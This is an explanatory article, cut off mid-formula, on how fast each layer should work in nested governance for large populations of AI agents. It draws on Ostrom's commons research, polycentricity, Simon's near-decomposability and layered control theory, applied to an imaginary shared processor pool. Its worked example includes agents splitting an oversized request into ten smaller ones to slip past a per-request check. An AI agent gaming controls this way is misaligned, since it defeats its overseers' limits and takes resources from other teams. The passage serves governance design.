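# Nested governance layers for large systems of AI agents, and how fast each layer should work

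## What are nested governance layers, and what is a layer's tempo?

In nested governance, smaller governing units sit inside larger ones and keep some authority of their own, as towns do inside provinces. Researchers have begun to propose similar arrangements for large populations of AI agents. In such a design, a fast program checks every action, a slower body adjusts the program's limits, and the slowest-changing rules determine who may adjust those limits. Each governance layer consists of a set of rules and the body or program that applies them, and it governs the actions or rules beneath it. A layer's tempo is how often it observes, how quickly it decides, and how long its decisions bind.

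These agents run on large language models, programs that produce text in response to text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent works in a loop. The model plans a step, then the surrounding software carries it out using the available tools and returns the result to the model, which plans again. By this definition, a program that answers once and stops is not an agent. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, and it can fail even when every agent works as intended. In a building, for example, agents from different vendors share one physical structure and may together cause a harm that none of them chose (Ghoroghi, 2026, *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*). A multi-agent system is open when its membership changes and its members have no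 common goal.

In ordinary speech, "institution" covers banks and universities, but the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the commons*, used it to mean a set of working rules. These settle who may decide, what they may or may not do, which procedures they follow, what information they must provide, and what each person gains or loses. A working rule is one that people know about, monitor and enforce, so a village's unwritten custom about who fishes where may count, while a statute that everyone ignores does not. Michael McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, distinguishes organisations, which have people who act on their behalf, from institutions, which only shape how others act. A layer combines the two, since it consists of rules and someone or something that applies them. Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Politics*,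 use "governance layer" differently, to mean a shared software standard from which online communities could assemble their own juries, elections and term limits.

In an imaginary example, a research organisation owns a pool of 600 processors that 1,000 of its agents share. Four layers govern the pool. The first, a program, checks each request for processors in a few milliseconds. The second, also a program, reviews all usage every ten minutes. The third, a small committee of staff, resets the agents' quotas once a week. The fourth is a charter that only people may amend, once a year. The size is in line with current proposals such as *AgentCity* (2026), which sets out a constitutional design for 1,000 agents, though those agents have different owners.

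### Three levels of rules

Elinor Ostrom distinguished three kinds of rule, following a 1982 essay she wrote with Larry Kiser, so four layers do not mean four kinds of rule. Operational rules govern day-to-day actions. They set when and where a farmer may draw water, who monitors whom, and what the penalty is for a violation. Collective-choice rules are the rules for making and changing operational rules. Constitutional rules determine who may make collective-choice rules, and how.

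In the pool, the limit on a single request and each agent's weekly quota are operational rules, which the first two layers apply. The committee's voting procedure and the range within which it may set a quota are collective-choice rules. Changing either requires a two-thirds vote of the organisation's team leaders, and that requirement is a constitutional rule. The charter contains both the collective-choice rules and the constitutional rule, so one layer can hold rules of two levels.

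Ostrom expected deeper levels to change more slowly. People change one set of rules under another set that stays fixed in the meantime; a committee cannot sensibly vote on quotas while its own voting rule is changing. Deeper changes are also usually harder to make, partly because they create uncertainty. People plan around the rules, and a change at any level unsettles what they expect of one another. The effects are also hard to predict. In her example, choosing between five and nine members for an irrigation association's governing body requires guesses about outcomes at several levels at once. But people can rely on rules that are hard to change. She illustrates the difference in pace with a college sports league, which reconsiders its rules at the end of each season, while the teams revise their strategies more often.

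Her claim describes what usually happens, and it ranks the levels without giving a speed for any of them. It also depends partly on work that people have to do and software may not. Farmers have to meet, argue and agree before they can change the constitution of an irrigation association. If a pool's charter is a file, a program with permission to edit it can change it as quickly as it changes a quota. Someone therefore has to build the slowness into a system of AI agents deliberately.

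Making a rule harder to amend than ordinary rules is called entrenchment. Ghoroghi treats it as a design choice about how hard amendment should be at each level, and includes it in a definition of a constitution for a multi-agent system. Under that definition, a constitution binds every agent regardless of who built it, governs how lower rules are made and repealed, requires a more demanding procedure to amend than those rules do, and is enforced by machinery separate from the agents. The definition comes from a research agenda for buildings and describes a proposal. It leaves open whether the agents have any part in making rules. In the pool they have none, which puts them in what Elinor Ostrom called a single-tier world, where they can only choose strategies within the rules.

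### Nested, polycentric and purely hierarchical governance

Nested governance can have a single authority at the top, but it doesn't have to. The dispute over the alternatives began with American cities. Reformers thought the typical metropolitan area had too many overlapping counties, cities and special districts, and they wanted to merge them into larger units. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called the single dominant centre that the reformers had in mind "Gargantua". They proposed to study the metropolis instead as a polycentric system, one with many formally independent centres of decision. They treated whether the centres actually form a system as an empirical question. To the extent that the centres compete, sign contracts or take their disputes to a central body, their behaviour can become orderly and predictable. For instance, newly founded cities in Los Angeles County bought police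 patrols from the county under contract and kept the option of running their own.

The word is older than that article. Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, traced it to essays by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, published as *The Logic of Liberty* in 1951. Polanyi contrasted a directed order, in which one ultimate authority commands subordinates through a unified chain, with a polycentric order, in which many elements act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Vincent Ostrom conceded that the 1961 article had seriously neglected these general rules. By his test, a political system is monocentric if a single office or decision structure has the final monopoly on determining, enforcing and altering legal relationships, and polycentric if many hold limited powers of this kind and none holds a monopoly. A mainly monocentric system can still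 contain polycentric parts, and a mainly polycentric system can contain monocentric ones.

Purely hierarchical governance corresponds to Polanyi's directed order: the top can direct any unit below it on any matter, so the lower units keep no authority of their own. Nesting requires that they keep some. It does not require more than one final authority, and McGinnis gives the case that shows the difference. In a strict federation every unit fits neatly inside a larger one, up to a single national authority. He calls such a system fragmented but not fully polycentric. The properties can combine in several ways:

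| Arrangement | Nested | Polycentric | Purely hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of command in which the top can direct any unit on any matter | No | No | Yes |
| A strict federation under one final authority | Yes | No | No |
| Separate computing pools, none inside another, that trade capacity under general rules of contract | No | Yes | No |
| Cities inside counties, with independent water districts that cross their borders | Yes | Yes | No |

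Mixtures like the one in the last row are common. McGinnis (2011), in *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance*, describes two kinds of governing body that typically coexist. General-purpose governments divide a population so that each person belongs to exactly one unit at each level. Special-purpose bodies fill the gaps between them, for example where a river basin crosses administrative borders. Each new body takes effort to design, set up and maintain, so a group with a problem will often prefer to use an existing one.

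The computing pool is nested, not polycentric, because all authority in it derives from one charter. Under that charter, the ten-minute review can slow an agent down without the committee's approval, and the committee can change a quota without a charter amendment. The arrangement would start to become polycentric if agents could move to a second pool with its own charter.

Experiments with language models may use a less demanding test for polycentricity. In *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), agents delegate decisions to other agents, called centres, and form constituencies around them. Agents can join or leave a constituency at set times. A period counts as polycentric when at least two constituencies of workable size exist at once. McGinnis also requires that jurisdictions overlap and that the centres adjust to one another, so the experiment's results may not hold for polycentricity in his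 sense.

### The three parts of tempo

Talk of fast and slow layers treats speed as a single quantity. It has three parts, which a designer can set separately: the interval between observations, the delay between an observation and the decision that follows, and the duration of commitment, meaning the time for which the decision binds. For the pool they might look like this:

| Layer | Observes | Takes to decide | Decision binds for |
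|---|---|---|---|
| Request check | Every request | 5 milliseconds | That request |
| Usage review | Every ten minutes | 5 seconds | Ten minutes |
| Quota committee | Every week | One hour | One week |
| Charter | Every year | Two months | At least one year |

The committee acts about a thousand times less often than the review, and the charter changes at most once every fifty or so committee meetings. These gaps give the faster layer time to settle before the slower one acts, which is the main argument for running the layers at different speeds.

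Interval and delay together determine how long a problem can run. If a layer observes at interval *I* and takes time *D* to decide, a problem that starts just after an observation goes uncorrected for *I* + *D*. The average for problems that start at random times is *I*/2 + *D*. For the usage review, the worst case is ten minutes and five seconds, and the average is a little over five minutes. Faster hardware would save at most five seconds, so a much quicker response requires a shorter interval. For the charter, the worst case is fourteen months.

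Commitment determines how long a mistaken decision lasts and how long agents can rely on a sound one. If the review checked usage every minute but kept each restriction in force for an hour, it would detect overuse early but keep restricting an agent long after the overuse had stopped. If it checked once an hour and its restrictions lapsed after ten minutes, an agent could overuse the pool without restriction for fifty minutes of every hour.

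Mathematical models sometimes merge these parts. In *The Phases of Hierarchy*, McCaul (2026) models a population that judges its environment at regular intervals and each time issues a mandate that stays in force for a time *T*, until the next judgement. *T* is therefore both the time between observations and the length of the commitment, and in the basic equations the decision takes no time. McCaul adds delay separately, as a deadline that a correction can miss on its way up through the layers. If the model becomes steadier with a longer *T*, that result alone doesn't show whether rarer observation or longer commitment caused it.

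### One excessive request, from the first layer to the fourth

Suppose an agent wants 200 processors, a third of the pool, for one hour. The operational rules allow at most 20 processors per request and at most 50 per agent at any moment, and each agent has a quota of 100 processor-hours a week. The quotas of a thousand agents add up to 100,000 processor-hours, just under the 100,800 that 600 processors can supply in a week.

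The first layer refuses the request within milliseconds, so the job never starts. This is regimentation, which makes violations impossible. Ghoroghi contrasts it with enforcement, which detects and punishes violations. But the check keeps no running total, so when the agent splits its job into ten requests for 20 processors each, all ten pass.

At the next review, at most ten minutes later, the usage record shows one agent with 200 processors, four times the limit. By the time the second layer acts, the agent may have used up to 34 processor-hours, about a third of its weekly quota. The second layer cuts the agent back to 20 processors until the following review. Because the violation has already happened, the second layer can only shorten it and impose a penalty.

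At the end of the week, the committee finds in the records that forty agents split their jobs in the same way. To close the gap for all of them, it orders a change to the first layer so that it counts everything an agent already holds. The agent's team then objects that its job was legitimate and needs 200 processor-hours. The charter only lets the committee set quotas between 50 and 150, so it can't grant 200 even for a legitimate job. It raises the agent's quota to 150 and takes the additional 50 from the 800 that the pool has to spare.

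The ceiling of 150 is a collective-choice rule, and only an amendment to the charter can change it. At the yearly review, the team leaders consider a proposal to let the committee go above 150 if another team gives up the hours. They debate it for two months and need a two-thirds majority to adopt it. By then the original job may be more than a year old, and the vote affects only what the committee may grant to later jobs.

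## What do human institutions show about nesting?

Most of what researchers know about nested governance comes from studies of people who share water, forests or fish. These are common-pool resources, which means that it is hard to keep people out and that whatever one person takes is unavailable to the rest. The imaginary pool of processors has the second property, but a program can refuse a user far more easily than a village can keep people out of a forest.

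In *Governing the commons*, Elinor Ostrom used many case studies to find out what long-lived communities of this kind had in common. They shared no specific rules, so she proposed eight broader design principles, which computer scientists have since tried to write into software. The first six describe a community with clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say for users in changing those rules, monitoring, penalties that rise with the offence, and cheap ways to settle disputes. The last two concern how the community relates to the bodies around and above it.

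### Nested enterprises and the right to organise

The eighth principle, "nested enterprises", is that successful communities organise their work in several layers, including harvesting, upkeep, enforcement and settling disputes. The seventh is that outside governments do not interfere with users' right to devise their own institutions. Nested governance needs both principles, because layers without that right form a pure hierarchy.

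A forest in Nepal shows what can happen without the seventh principle. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, retell how the municipality of Dhulikhel banned all harvesting in the forest, where villagers had customarily gathered leaf litter for animal bedding and fallen twigs for firewood. Compliance was poor, and the forest came under heavy pressure. The local authorities also paid the guards, whereas in Jylachitti, another forest in the same hills, every household contributed to the guards' wages and the users supervised their work.

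Upper layers matter because a resource is often larger than the community that uses it. A village can manage its own stretch of canal well and still run dry if the people upstream take too much. Many traditional irrigation systems therefore have levels of organisation that follow the branching of the canals. A larger unit can also settle disputes that the smaller ones can't. In *Foundational aspects of polycentric governance*, Thiel and Moser give the example of farmers who are unhappy with their share of water in a drought and need a higher jurisdiction or a court to check their claims.

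When such a venue is missing, a conflict can run for years. At Chilika Lake in India, outsiders began to compete with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s. By 1999 the dispute had turned violent and four people had been shot. The national government stepped in to mediate only after that.

### The acequias of northern New Mexico

An acequia is both an irrigation ditch and the association of farmers who maintain it. The acequias of New Mexico have lasted through several changes of national government. Decisions about their water are made at very different speeds.

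The quickest decisions concern whose turn it is to draw water. Farmers water one section of land before moving to the next, so everyone can see who is drawing water, and monitoring takes little effort. The next layer up is the rule for sharing. When water is plentiful in the Taos Valley, each member of an acequia (a community irrigation system) receives water in proportion to the land they own and owes upkeep in the same proportion. The acequia departs from that rule whenever water becomes scarce, so that every member has enough to survive.

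Disputes between acequias go to outside courts. Cox and colleagues report that the acequias still share water under several agreements that territorial probate courts brokered more than a hundred years ago. The courts' decisions bind for a very long time, but the courts act only when somebody brings them a dispute, rather than checking the ditches at regular intervals. An upper layer can therefore be useful even if it is idle most of the time.

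One case can show how layers fit together, but showing that the acequias lasted because of the courts would require a comparison with communities that failed.

### How the principles fare in published cases

Cox and colleagues made such a comparison using 77 cases, which they drew from the more detailed of 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. They counted a case as a success if it reported good long-term management of the resource, and as a failure if it reported a clear breakdown. They split three of Ostrom's eight principles in two, making eleven, and recorded whether each was present or absent in each case. They left a blank where the description was unclear.

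| Design principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 (94%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 (85%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 (100%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 (77%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |
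| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 (91%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Monitors answer to the users or are users | 27 of 29 (93%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Penalties rise with the offence | 13 of 17 (76%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 (93%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Right to organise | 28 of 31 (90%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 (87%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

Of the eleven principles, nesting shows the smallest gap between successes and failures. It also has the lowest correlation with success, 0.26 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It is the only principle that misses the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. If nesting and success were unrelated, an association at least this strong would still appear by chance about 6.5% of the time.

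However, that threshold matters little here, because the figures for nesting and for the right to organise differ by a single case. If one more successful community had been nested, the two rows would be identical, and nesting would have passed at 3.2%. More importantly, only 11 of the 51 communities had no nesting. Four of those 11 succeeded, compared with 27 of the 40 that were nested. This is modest evidence for nesting, and coding a few cases differently could strengthen or eliminate it.

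Adding more cases of the same kind would not resolve the other doubts about this evidence. The communities were not a random sample, so the percentages describe the published literature and may not hold for villages worldwide. The nesting comparison also leaves out 26 of the 77 cases because the outcome or the presence of layers was unclear. The coding is crude and counts two layers the same as five. It also doesn't record how often any layer acts, so the comparison provides no evidence about how fast layers should work.

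The correlation between nesting and survival also doesn't show that one causes the other. Communities that last may have had more time to build federations, or a tolerant government may encourage both survival and nesting. Correlations can be misleading. In a study of 95 Indian forests, which Cox and colleagues discuss, forests with guards were in worse condition than those without, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was already in trouble.

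*Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) re-examined 69 of the same cases to find which principles occur together. It defined success more strictly, requiring the absence of conflict and distrust as well as a healthy resource, and 39 cases met this definition. Successful communities had an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, compared with 4.3 for unsuccessful ones. The paper's text reports that every case with ten or eleven principles succeeded, but its breakdown gives success rates of 86% for irrigation systems and 83% for forests with that many, so the pattern is strong but has exceptions.

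They used qualitative comparative analysis to study combinations of conditions. This method records whether each condition is present or absent in each case, then searches for conditions that every success shares and for combinations that reliably produce success. It needs complete information, which only 27 cases had. They ran it on those cases, then twice more on the full set, treating every missing entry first as absent and then as present, to see which results still held.

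Two principles were important for forests, fisheries and irrigation alike: rules that suit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions. Clear boundaries around the users mattered for mobile resources such as tuna, while monitoring mattered more for stationary ones. Nesting was present in 40 of the 53 cases that the coders could judge, but it is not among the main findings.

Baggio and colleagues also argue that any single principle reveals very little on its own. If they are right, the weak correlation for nesting may understate its value. For example, a district council may help a village much more if the village can monitor its own ditch. The data are compatible with this reading but don't establish it. The two studies also share their cases, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

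### Five thousand game servers

Online games offer far larger samples. *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (Frey and Sumner, 2018) followed servers for Minecraft, a game in which players build a shared world. Each server is paid for by an amateur administrator, who has to control vandals and ration memory and processing power. Administrators make rules by installing plugins, small programs that can ban a player, log every change to the world, or limit the size of the map to save disk space.

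Over two years, Frey and Sumner queried some 370,000 servers several times a day. They kept the 5,216 that had survived for at least a month and reported enough about their rules. They measured success as the size of a server's core group (players who returned at least once a week for four weeks in a row) relative to the number of players the administrator had planned for. Only 35% of administrators ever attracted a core group beyond themselves. The sample includes thousands of failures, more than case studies of villages can, but it leaves out servers that folded in the first month.

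The number of rules had no clear relation to success overall, but among servers planned for more players, those with more rules tended to have a larger core group. After accounting for the number of rules, a greater variety of rule types was associated with less success as server size increased. Larger servers also relied more on plugins that strengthen the administrator. Frey and Sumner suggest that players may prefer a strong administrator, since they can easily leave a bad one, but these plugins had no significant relation to success at any size.

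The study is at best indirect evidence about nesting, because it counts rules, and a single administrator can set many rules. Administrators have complete control by default, so most of these communities are closer to a pure hierarchy than to nested governance. Frey and Sumner also acknowledge that the direction of causation is uncertain, because a busy server gives its administrator more reasons to install rules. The study's most relevant finding for large populations of agents is that the need for formal rules seems to grow with size, but the range of sizes is limited. The median server planned for six players at once, and the largest for 284.

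### Why several centres can work badly together

A system can have many layers and centres of decision and still govern badly. Carlisle (2018), in *Governing Complexity*, a doctoral thesis, set out to specify when polycentric governance delivers what its supporters expect of it. He lists three advantages. The system adapts to change, its institutions fit the problem, and a failure in one place does limited damage because other bodies do similar work. He then names seven conditions that make these advantages more likely:

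- The centres use different kinds of institutions.
- General rules and norms apply to all of them.
- They have links across levels, or other ways to deliberate and learn.
- Someone can hold them to account.
- They have several ways, formal and informal, to resolve conflicts.
- They exist at different levels and across political borders.
- The authority of each centre covers the same area as the problem it handles.

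Carlisle and his adviser, Rebecca Gruby, published an article on the model in 2019. The thesis also applies the model to a small-scale fishery on the Northern Reef of Palau, a Pacific island nation, where governance had moved from the local community to a polycentric system. The fishery did not fully achieve the expected advantages. Carlisle attributes this partly to gaps in its institutions and partly to how the system had become polycentric.

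With a list like this, supporters can explain any failure by saying that some condition was missing. That explanation is an excuse unless the conditions can also predict failures, and there is little evidence that they can. Thiel and Moser, who are sympathetic to the theory, concede that nobody has satisfactorily shown that the general rules behind polycentric governance are either necessary or sufficient for it.

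The last condition on the list is also hard to meet for every problem at once. Northern European countries mostly manage water within administrative borders, which makes it easier to coordinate water with farming and public health but harder to coordinate everyone who affects a single river. Many southern countries organise by river basin and have the opposite problem. A designer who divides agents into units faces the same choice, because grouping them by team will separate agents that share machines.

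Polycentric systems can also undermine themselves. In the Ostrom Workshop's video *PG sustainability and distributed stewardship*, McGinnis argues that scholars have relied too much on the idea that order emerges automatically. He argues that everything participants do strengthens or weakens the system, so they all share responsibility for maintaining it. Jack Mewhirter and his co-authors found that a decision in one policy forum can worsen outcomes in another, according to UC Davis' *Polycentric Governance* (2017).

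Nesting is meant to let a higher layer settle such conflicts, but a higher layer can also absorb the layers below it. In Portugal, the central state founded companies to supply and treat water, and over two decades the sector moved towards one nationwide provider under a weak regulator. Thiel and Moser think this reduced the scope for polycentric governance. They could not assess its effect on performance, and they say a single provider may have been the best solution for Portugal at the time. In *Putting Polycentric Governance into Practice*, Bruns (2017) likewise warns against assuming that polycentric governance is always better than hierarchy.

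The evidence covers gradual shifts of this kind least well. Baldwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed the field in *Empirical research on polycentric governance* and found that most studies don't address how polycentric systems change over time. Studying a system at a single point in time can't show whether its layers are stable or slowly collapsing into one.

Another objection is that villagers may have the right to change their rules on paper while a few local families or outside officials make the real decisions. A coder who looks for formal institutions can easily miss this. In Endabeg, a village in Tanzania, residents belonged to the assembly that was supposed to decide about grazing land, but the assembly was ineffective. Cox and colleagues answer that these critics object to the way powerful people can make participation meaningless, not to participation that works.

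That reply defends the principle but doesn't solve the practical problem. In Rajasthan, India, the Foundation for Ecological Security found that groups of forest users tended to leave out poorer people, who own little land and depend on the commons for fuel, food and grazing. Bruns describes how it now organises whole habitations, the small settlements where people meet every day, and links them to their neighbours and to government agencies. This brings more people into the lowest layer, though a powerful family can still dominate a larger meeting.

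### What AI agents may lack

Some critics think the design principles miss what holds these communities together. Cox and colleagues report Singleton and Taylor's argument that the successful groups in Ostrom's book were communities of "mutually vulnerable actors". Farmers on the same ditch can harm one another, and they expect to meet again for years. AI agents may be unable to harm one another and may not expect to meet again.

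Penalties that rise with each offence only work if the monitor can recognise a repeat offender. Minecraft players keep the same ID when they move between servers, so they can keep their friendships and reputations. But an operator can copy an agent or restart it under a new name, and the new agent has a clean record. So the usage review for the pool of processors would have to record violations against the team that runs the agent.

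A farmer who leaves would have to give up land and livelihood, while a player can leave easily. An agent might be able to switch pools in seconds, or its owner might make that decision for it. These two situations call for different rules, and villages offer little guidance on either.

An agent may also have no stake in the resource. Among 48 irrigation communities in south India, those with closer ties to towns and markets generally cooperated less, and Cox and colleagues suggest that such ties often make people less dependent on the shared resource. An agent does not depend on its processor-hours for a living. If it loses them, the team waiting for the results is harmed, which is a good reason for the pool's charter to give team leaders the vote on amendments.

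## Why can layers that work at different speeds steady a system?

Studies of villages and game servers show little about how fast a layer should work. The arguments for running layers at different speeds come mostly from mathematics and engineering. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon made an early one while trying to explain why so many complex systems consist of parts within parts.

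### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and an unfinished piece falls apart whenever its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so a call can destroy almost a whole watch. Hora first makes 100 units of ten parts, joins these into ten larger units, and then joins those into a watch. He therefore completes 111 small assemblies of ten pieces each, and a call destroys only the one he is working on.

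Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, works out how much this matters if there is a 1% chance of a call at each step. If *p* is that chance, adding one more piece takes 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average, and after every failure the watchmaker has to rebuild everything up to that piece. An assembly of *k* pieces therefore takes an average of

(1/(1 − *p*)ᵏ − 1) / *p*

steps. Tempus, with *k* = 1,000, needs 2,316,257 steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each small assembly and 1,174 for the watch, so he is 1,973 times as fast as Tempus. Simon put the figure at about 4,000, because he multiplied three ratios that don't combine in that way.

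The advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. If it never rang, Tempus would need 1,000 steps and Hora 1,110, because joining the units is extra work. By the same formula, Hora is only about one and a half times as fast as Tempus with one call per 1,000 steps, and the two are equally fast at roughly one call per 5,000. Layering adds a fixed amount of work, so it helps only where things go wrong often enough.

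This story shows how layering contains damage, since a failure in one unit leaves the finished units intact, but speed plays no part in it. It is also an argument about which systems survive, and Saltzer warns against reading it as advice to start every design with a hierarchy. A newly invented system may not have existed long enough for the badly organised versions to disappear, and large populations of AI agents are new. He adds some drawbacks that Simon left out. The right division into parts can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible ones, and the wrong division may rule out something the system needs to do.

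### Parts that settle before the whole

Simon's other argument does involve speed. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside each part are much stronger than those between parts. His example was heat in a building, where thin partitions divide each room into cubicles and thicker walls separate the rooms.

Take a small version with two rooms of two cubicles each and perfect insulation around the building. Each degree of difference between two cubicles changes the temperature of each by 1 degree per hour if they share a room, and by a hundredth of that if they don't. The cubicles in one room start at 26 and 18 degrees, and those in the other at 16 and 12. After two hours, the first pair are within 0.14 degrees of each other and the second pair within 0.07, but the average temperatures of the two rooms still differ by 7.4 degrees, down from 8. A difference inside a room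 halves every 21 minutes, while the difference between the rooms takes 17 hours to halve.

Ando and Simon (1961) showed in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* that this holds for a whole class of systems. A nearly decomposable system behaves approximately like a set of independent parts plus a summary system with one variable for each part. An observer can study each room separately in the short run, and can ignore the cubicles and follow one average per room in the long run.

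This result is the main reason to expect that a slow upper layer can govern well. If the 1,000 agents in the pool of processors belonged to 40 teams, and agents mostly affected others in their own team, the committee could follow 40 totals, one for each team. It would not need to track minute-to-minute changes inside a team, because those would have settled by the weekly meeting.

Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, showed that for systems that move between states by chance, the approximation is more accurate when the strongest coupling between parts is weak and each part holds together firmly. A team made up of two groups with hardly any contact does not meet the second condition. It will not settle quickly, and its total will not show what each group is doing.

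Making the building's walls leakier soon destroys the separation between fast and slow changes. If heat passed between rooms half as easily as inside them, temperature differences within a room would halve in 14 minutes and differences between rooms in 21. There would no longer be a period when temperatures had evened out within each room but not across the building.

Simon hoped that links cutting across the hierarchy would usually be weak enough to ignore. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, thought this a little optimistic. He argued that such links are nonlinear, so a small disturbance passing through one may have a large effect that is hard to predict. His objection has some force for AI agents. Two teams may exchange no messages and have no link on an organisation chart, yet run on the same language model, so the same flaw could make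 both flood the pool at the same time.

### Time-scale separation

In the building, the difference in speed follows from the strength of the links. A more general approach starts from the speeds themselves. Bakker (2025), in *Multi-Agent, Multi-Scale Systems with the Koopman Operator*, uses equations of this kind for agents that each have a slow and a fast part. Reduced to one slow quantity *x* and one fast quantity *y*, they become

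*dx/dt* = *f*(*x*, *y*)

*dy/dt* = *g*(*x*, *y*) / ε

The left-hand sides are the rates at which *x* and *y* change, and ε is a small positive number. When ε is 0.01, dividing by it multiplies the rate by 100, so *y* moves about 100 times as fast as *x*. As ε shrinks towards zero, *y* has time to settle before *x* has moved noticeably. The equation *g*(*x*, *y*) = 0 can then replace the second equation, and it gives the settled value of *y* for each *x*. Putting that value into the first equation leaves a single equation for *x*, the slow quantity.

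For a rough model of the pool, let *x* be the total quota and *y* the usage, with time in weeks. Usage moves towards the quota, and the committee raises the quota when usage is below a target *c* and lowers it when usage is above:

*dx/dt* = *c* − *y*

*dy/dt* = (*x* − *y*) / ε

The settled value of *y* is *x*, so the pair reduces to *dx/dt* = *c* − *x*, and the quota approaches the target smoothly without overshooting it. The full pair does the same when ε is at most a quarter, and at ε = 0.01 the simplified equation gives the speed of approach to within about 1%. When the two processes are equally fast (ε = 1), the committee reacts to usage that has not yet caught up with its last decision. If the target rises, usage overshoots it by 16% of the increase. If usage is four times slower than the committee (ε = 4), the overshoot is 44%.

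Separating the speeds therefore steadies the system, because the slow layer responds to a settled value rather than a passing one. It also makes the system simpler to analyse, reducing ten equations to four in Bakker's demonstration with two agents. This reduction matters most when each agent pursues its own goal, since finding a point from which no agent would gain by deviating is harder than optimising for all of them at once. But it doesn't remove the conflict between the agents, because a self-interested agent still ignores the harm its actions do to the others, however quickly its fast part settles.

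A theorem that the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov published in 1952 gives the conditions under which the replacement is valid. For any fixed *x*, the fast process must have a settled value and return to it by itself after a disturbance. It must also start close enough to be drawn there. Even then, the approximation is guaranteed only for a limited time unless the simplified slow equation is also stable, and it does not describe the brief initial period in which *y* is still settling.

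The stability of the fast process matters most. Suppose that agents who see others exceeding the quota start hoarding processors, so that usage moves away from the quota and the second equation becomes *dy/dt* = (*y* − *x*) / ε. Setting *dy/dt* to zero still gives *y* = *x*, but usage never settles there because even the smallest gap between the two grows, and it grows faster when ε is smaller. A slow committee can't correct a fast layer like this one, so somebody has to stabilise the fast layer first.

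It is also easy to measure the wrong speed. The agents' behaviour has to settle before the committee acts again, so the committee's pace should be compared with how quickly the agents adapt. If they take three weeks to adapt to a new quota, a committee that meets every week will be reacting to an unfinished response. This holds even though the pool's usage review runs about a thousand times as often as the committee meets, because the review is only a program that applies limits.

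### A fast, simple layer under a slow, flexible one

So far, the slow layer has only had to wait for the fast one. Engineers who build robots and aircraft also use the difference in speed to get a combination of abilities that no single layer has. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes this pattern, which the Apollo spacecraft already used when a guidance layer planned the route and a faster control layer kept the craft on it. A robot typically has three such layers. The top one chooses goals, the middle one plans a path, and the bottom one corrects deviations from it, often more than 1,000 times a second. At that speed, the bottom layer has time only for simple calculations, such as a correction proportional to the error. The planner can look far ahead, but it needs more time and works with a simplified model of the robot.

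Their model of a cyclist on a rough trail shows why the combination helps. One loop of nerves and muscles corrects for bumps, which come without warning, and another steers through turns, which the cyclist can see in advance. A nerve of a given size can't be both fast and precise. If a signal takes *T* steps to arrive and carries *R* bits of information, the largest error from bumps of size 1 is *T* + 1/(2ᴿ − 1). Delay doesn't matter for turns that are visible early enough, so the largest error from turns is their size multiplied by 1/(2ᴿ − 1).

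As an illustration, let a fast nerve take 1 step and carry 1 bit, let a slow one take 10 steps and carry 10 bits, and let the turns be ten times as large as the bumps:

| Nerve for bumps | Nerve for turns | Largest total error |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 10.01 |
| Fast | Fast | 12.00 |
| Fast | Slow | 2.01 |

The cyclist reacts too late to bumps with two slow nerves, and steers too crudely for the turns with two fast ones. Having one of each reduces the error by about 80%. Matni and colleagues call such a combination a "diversity-enabled sweet spot" and point out that human nerves differ in this way. The optic nerve has about a million thin fibres, while the nerve that senses head movement for reflexes has about 20,000 fibres that are more than four times as thick and so carry signals faster.

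They also report an experiment in which people steered along a winding trail on a screen while a motor shook the wheel to simulate bumps. The errors with bumps and turns together were similar to the sum of the errors with each alone, which suggests that the two loops can be studied separately. But the correlation between the summed and combined errors was only 0.57, so much of the variation remains unexplained.

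The advantage disappears if both tasks are alike, or if a turn comes into view too late for the slow loop to react. The pool should have the same limits. The request check can stop a sudden excess and the committee can weigh which teams need more capacity, and neither could do the other's work. But if the teams' needs changed completely every day, the committee would always be allocating processors for needs that no longer existed.

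#### What the error below allows above

The planner has to send a path to the layer below, and that layer has to report how far the robot strays from it, which is the tracking error. This error limits which paths the planner can safely choose. If a robot can stray by up to 20 centimetres, a path that passes 10 centimetres from a wall is unsafe.

A theorem in the same paper makes this precise for a planner that issues a safe speed and a fast layer that follows it. Suppose the planner allows the robot to approach an obstacle at no more than α times the remaining distance. With α = 1 per second, that means at most 2 metres per second from 2 metres away and half a metre per second from half a metre away. Suppose also that the fast layer shrinks the gap between the actual and the ordered speed at an exponential rate λ. If λ is greater than α, the robot stays safe provided that its initial distance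 from the obstacle is at least

*K* × *M* × (initial gap in speed) / (λ − α)

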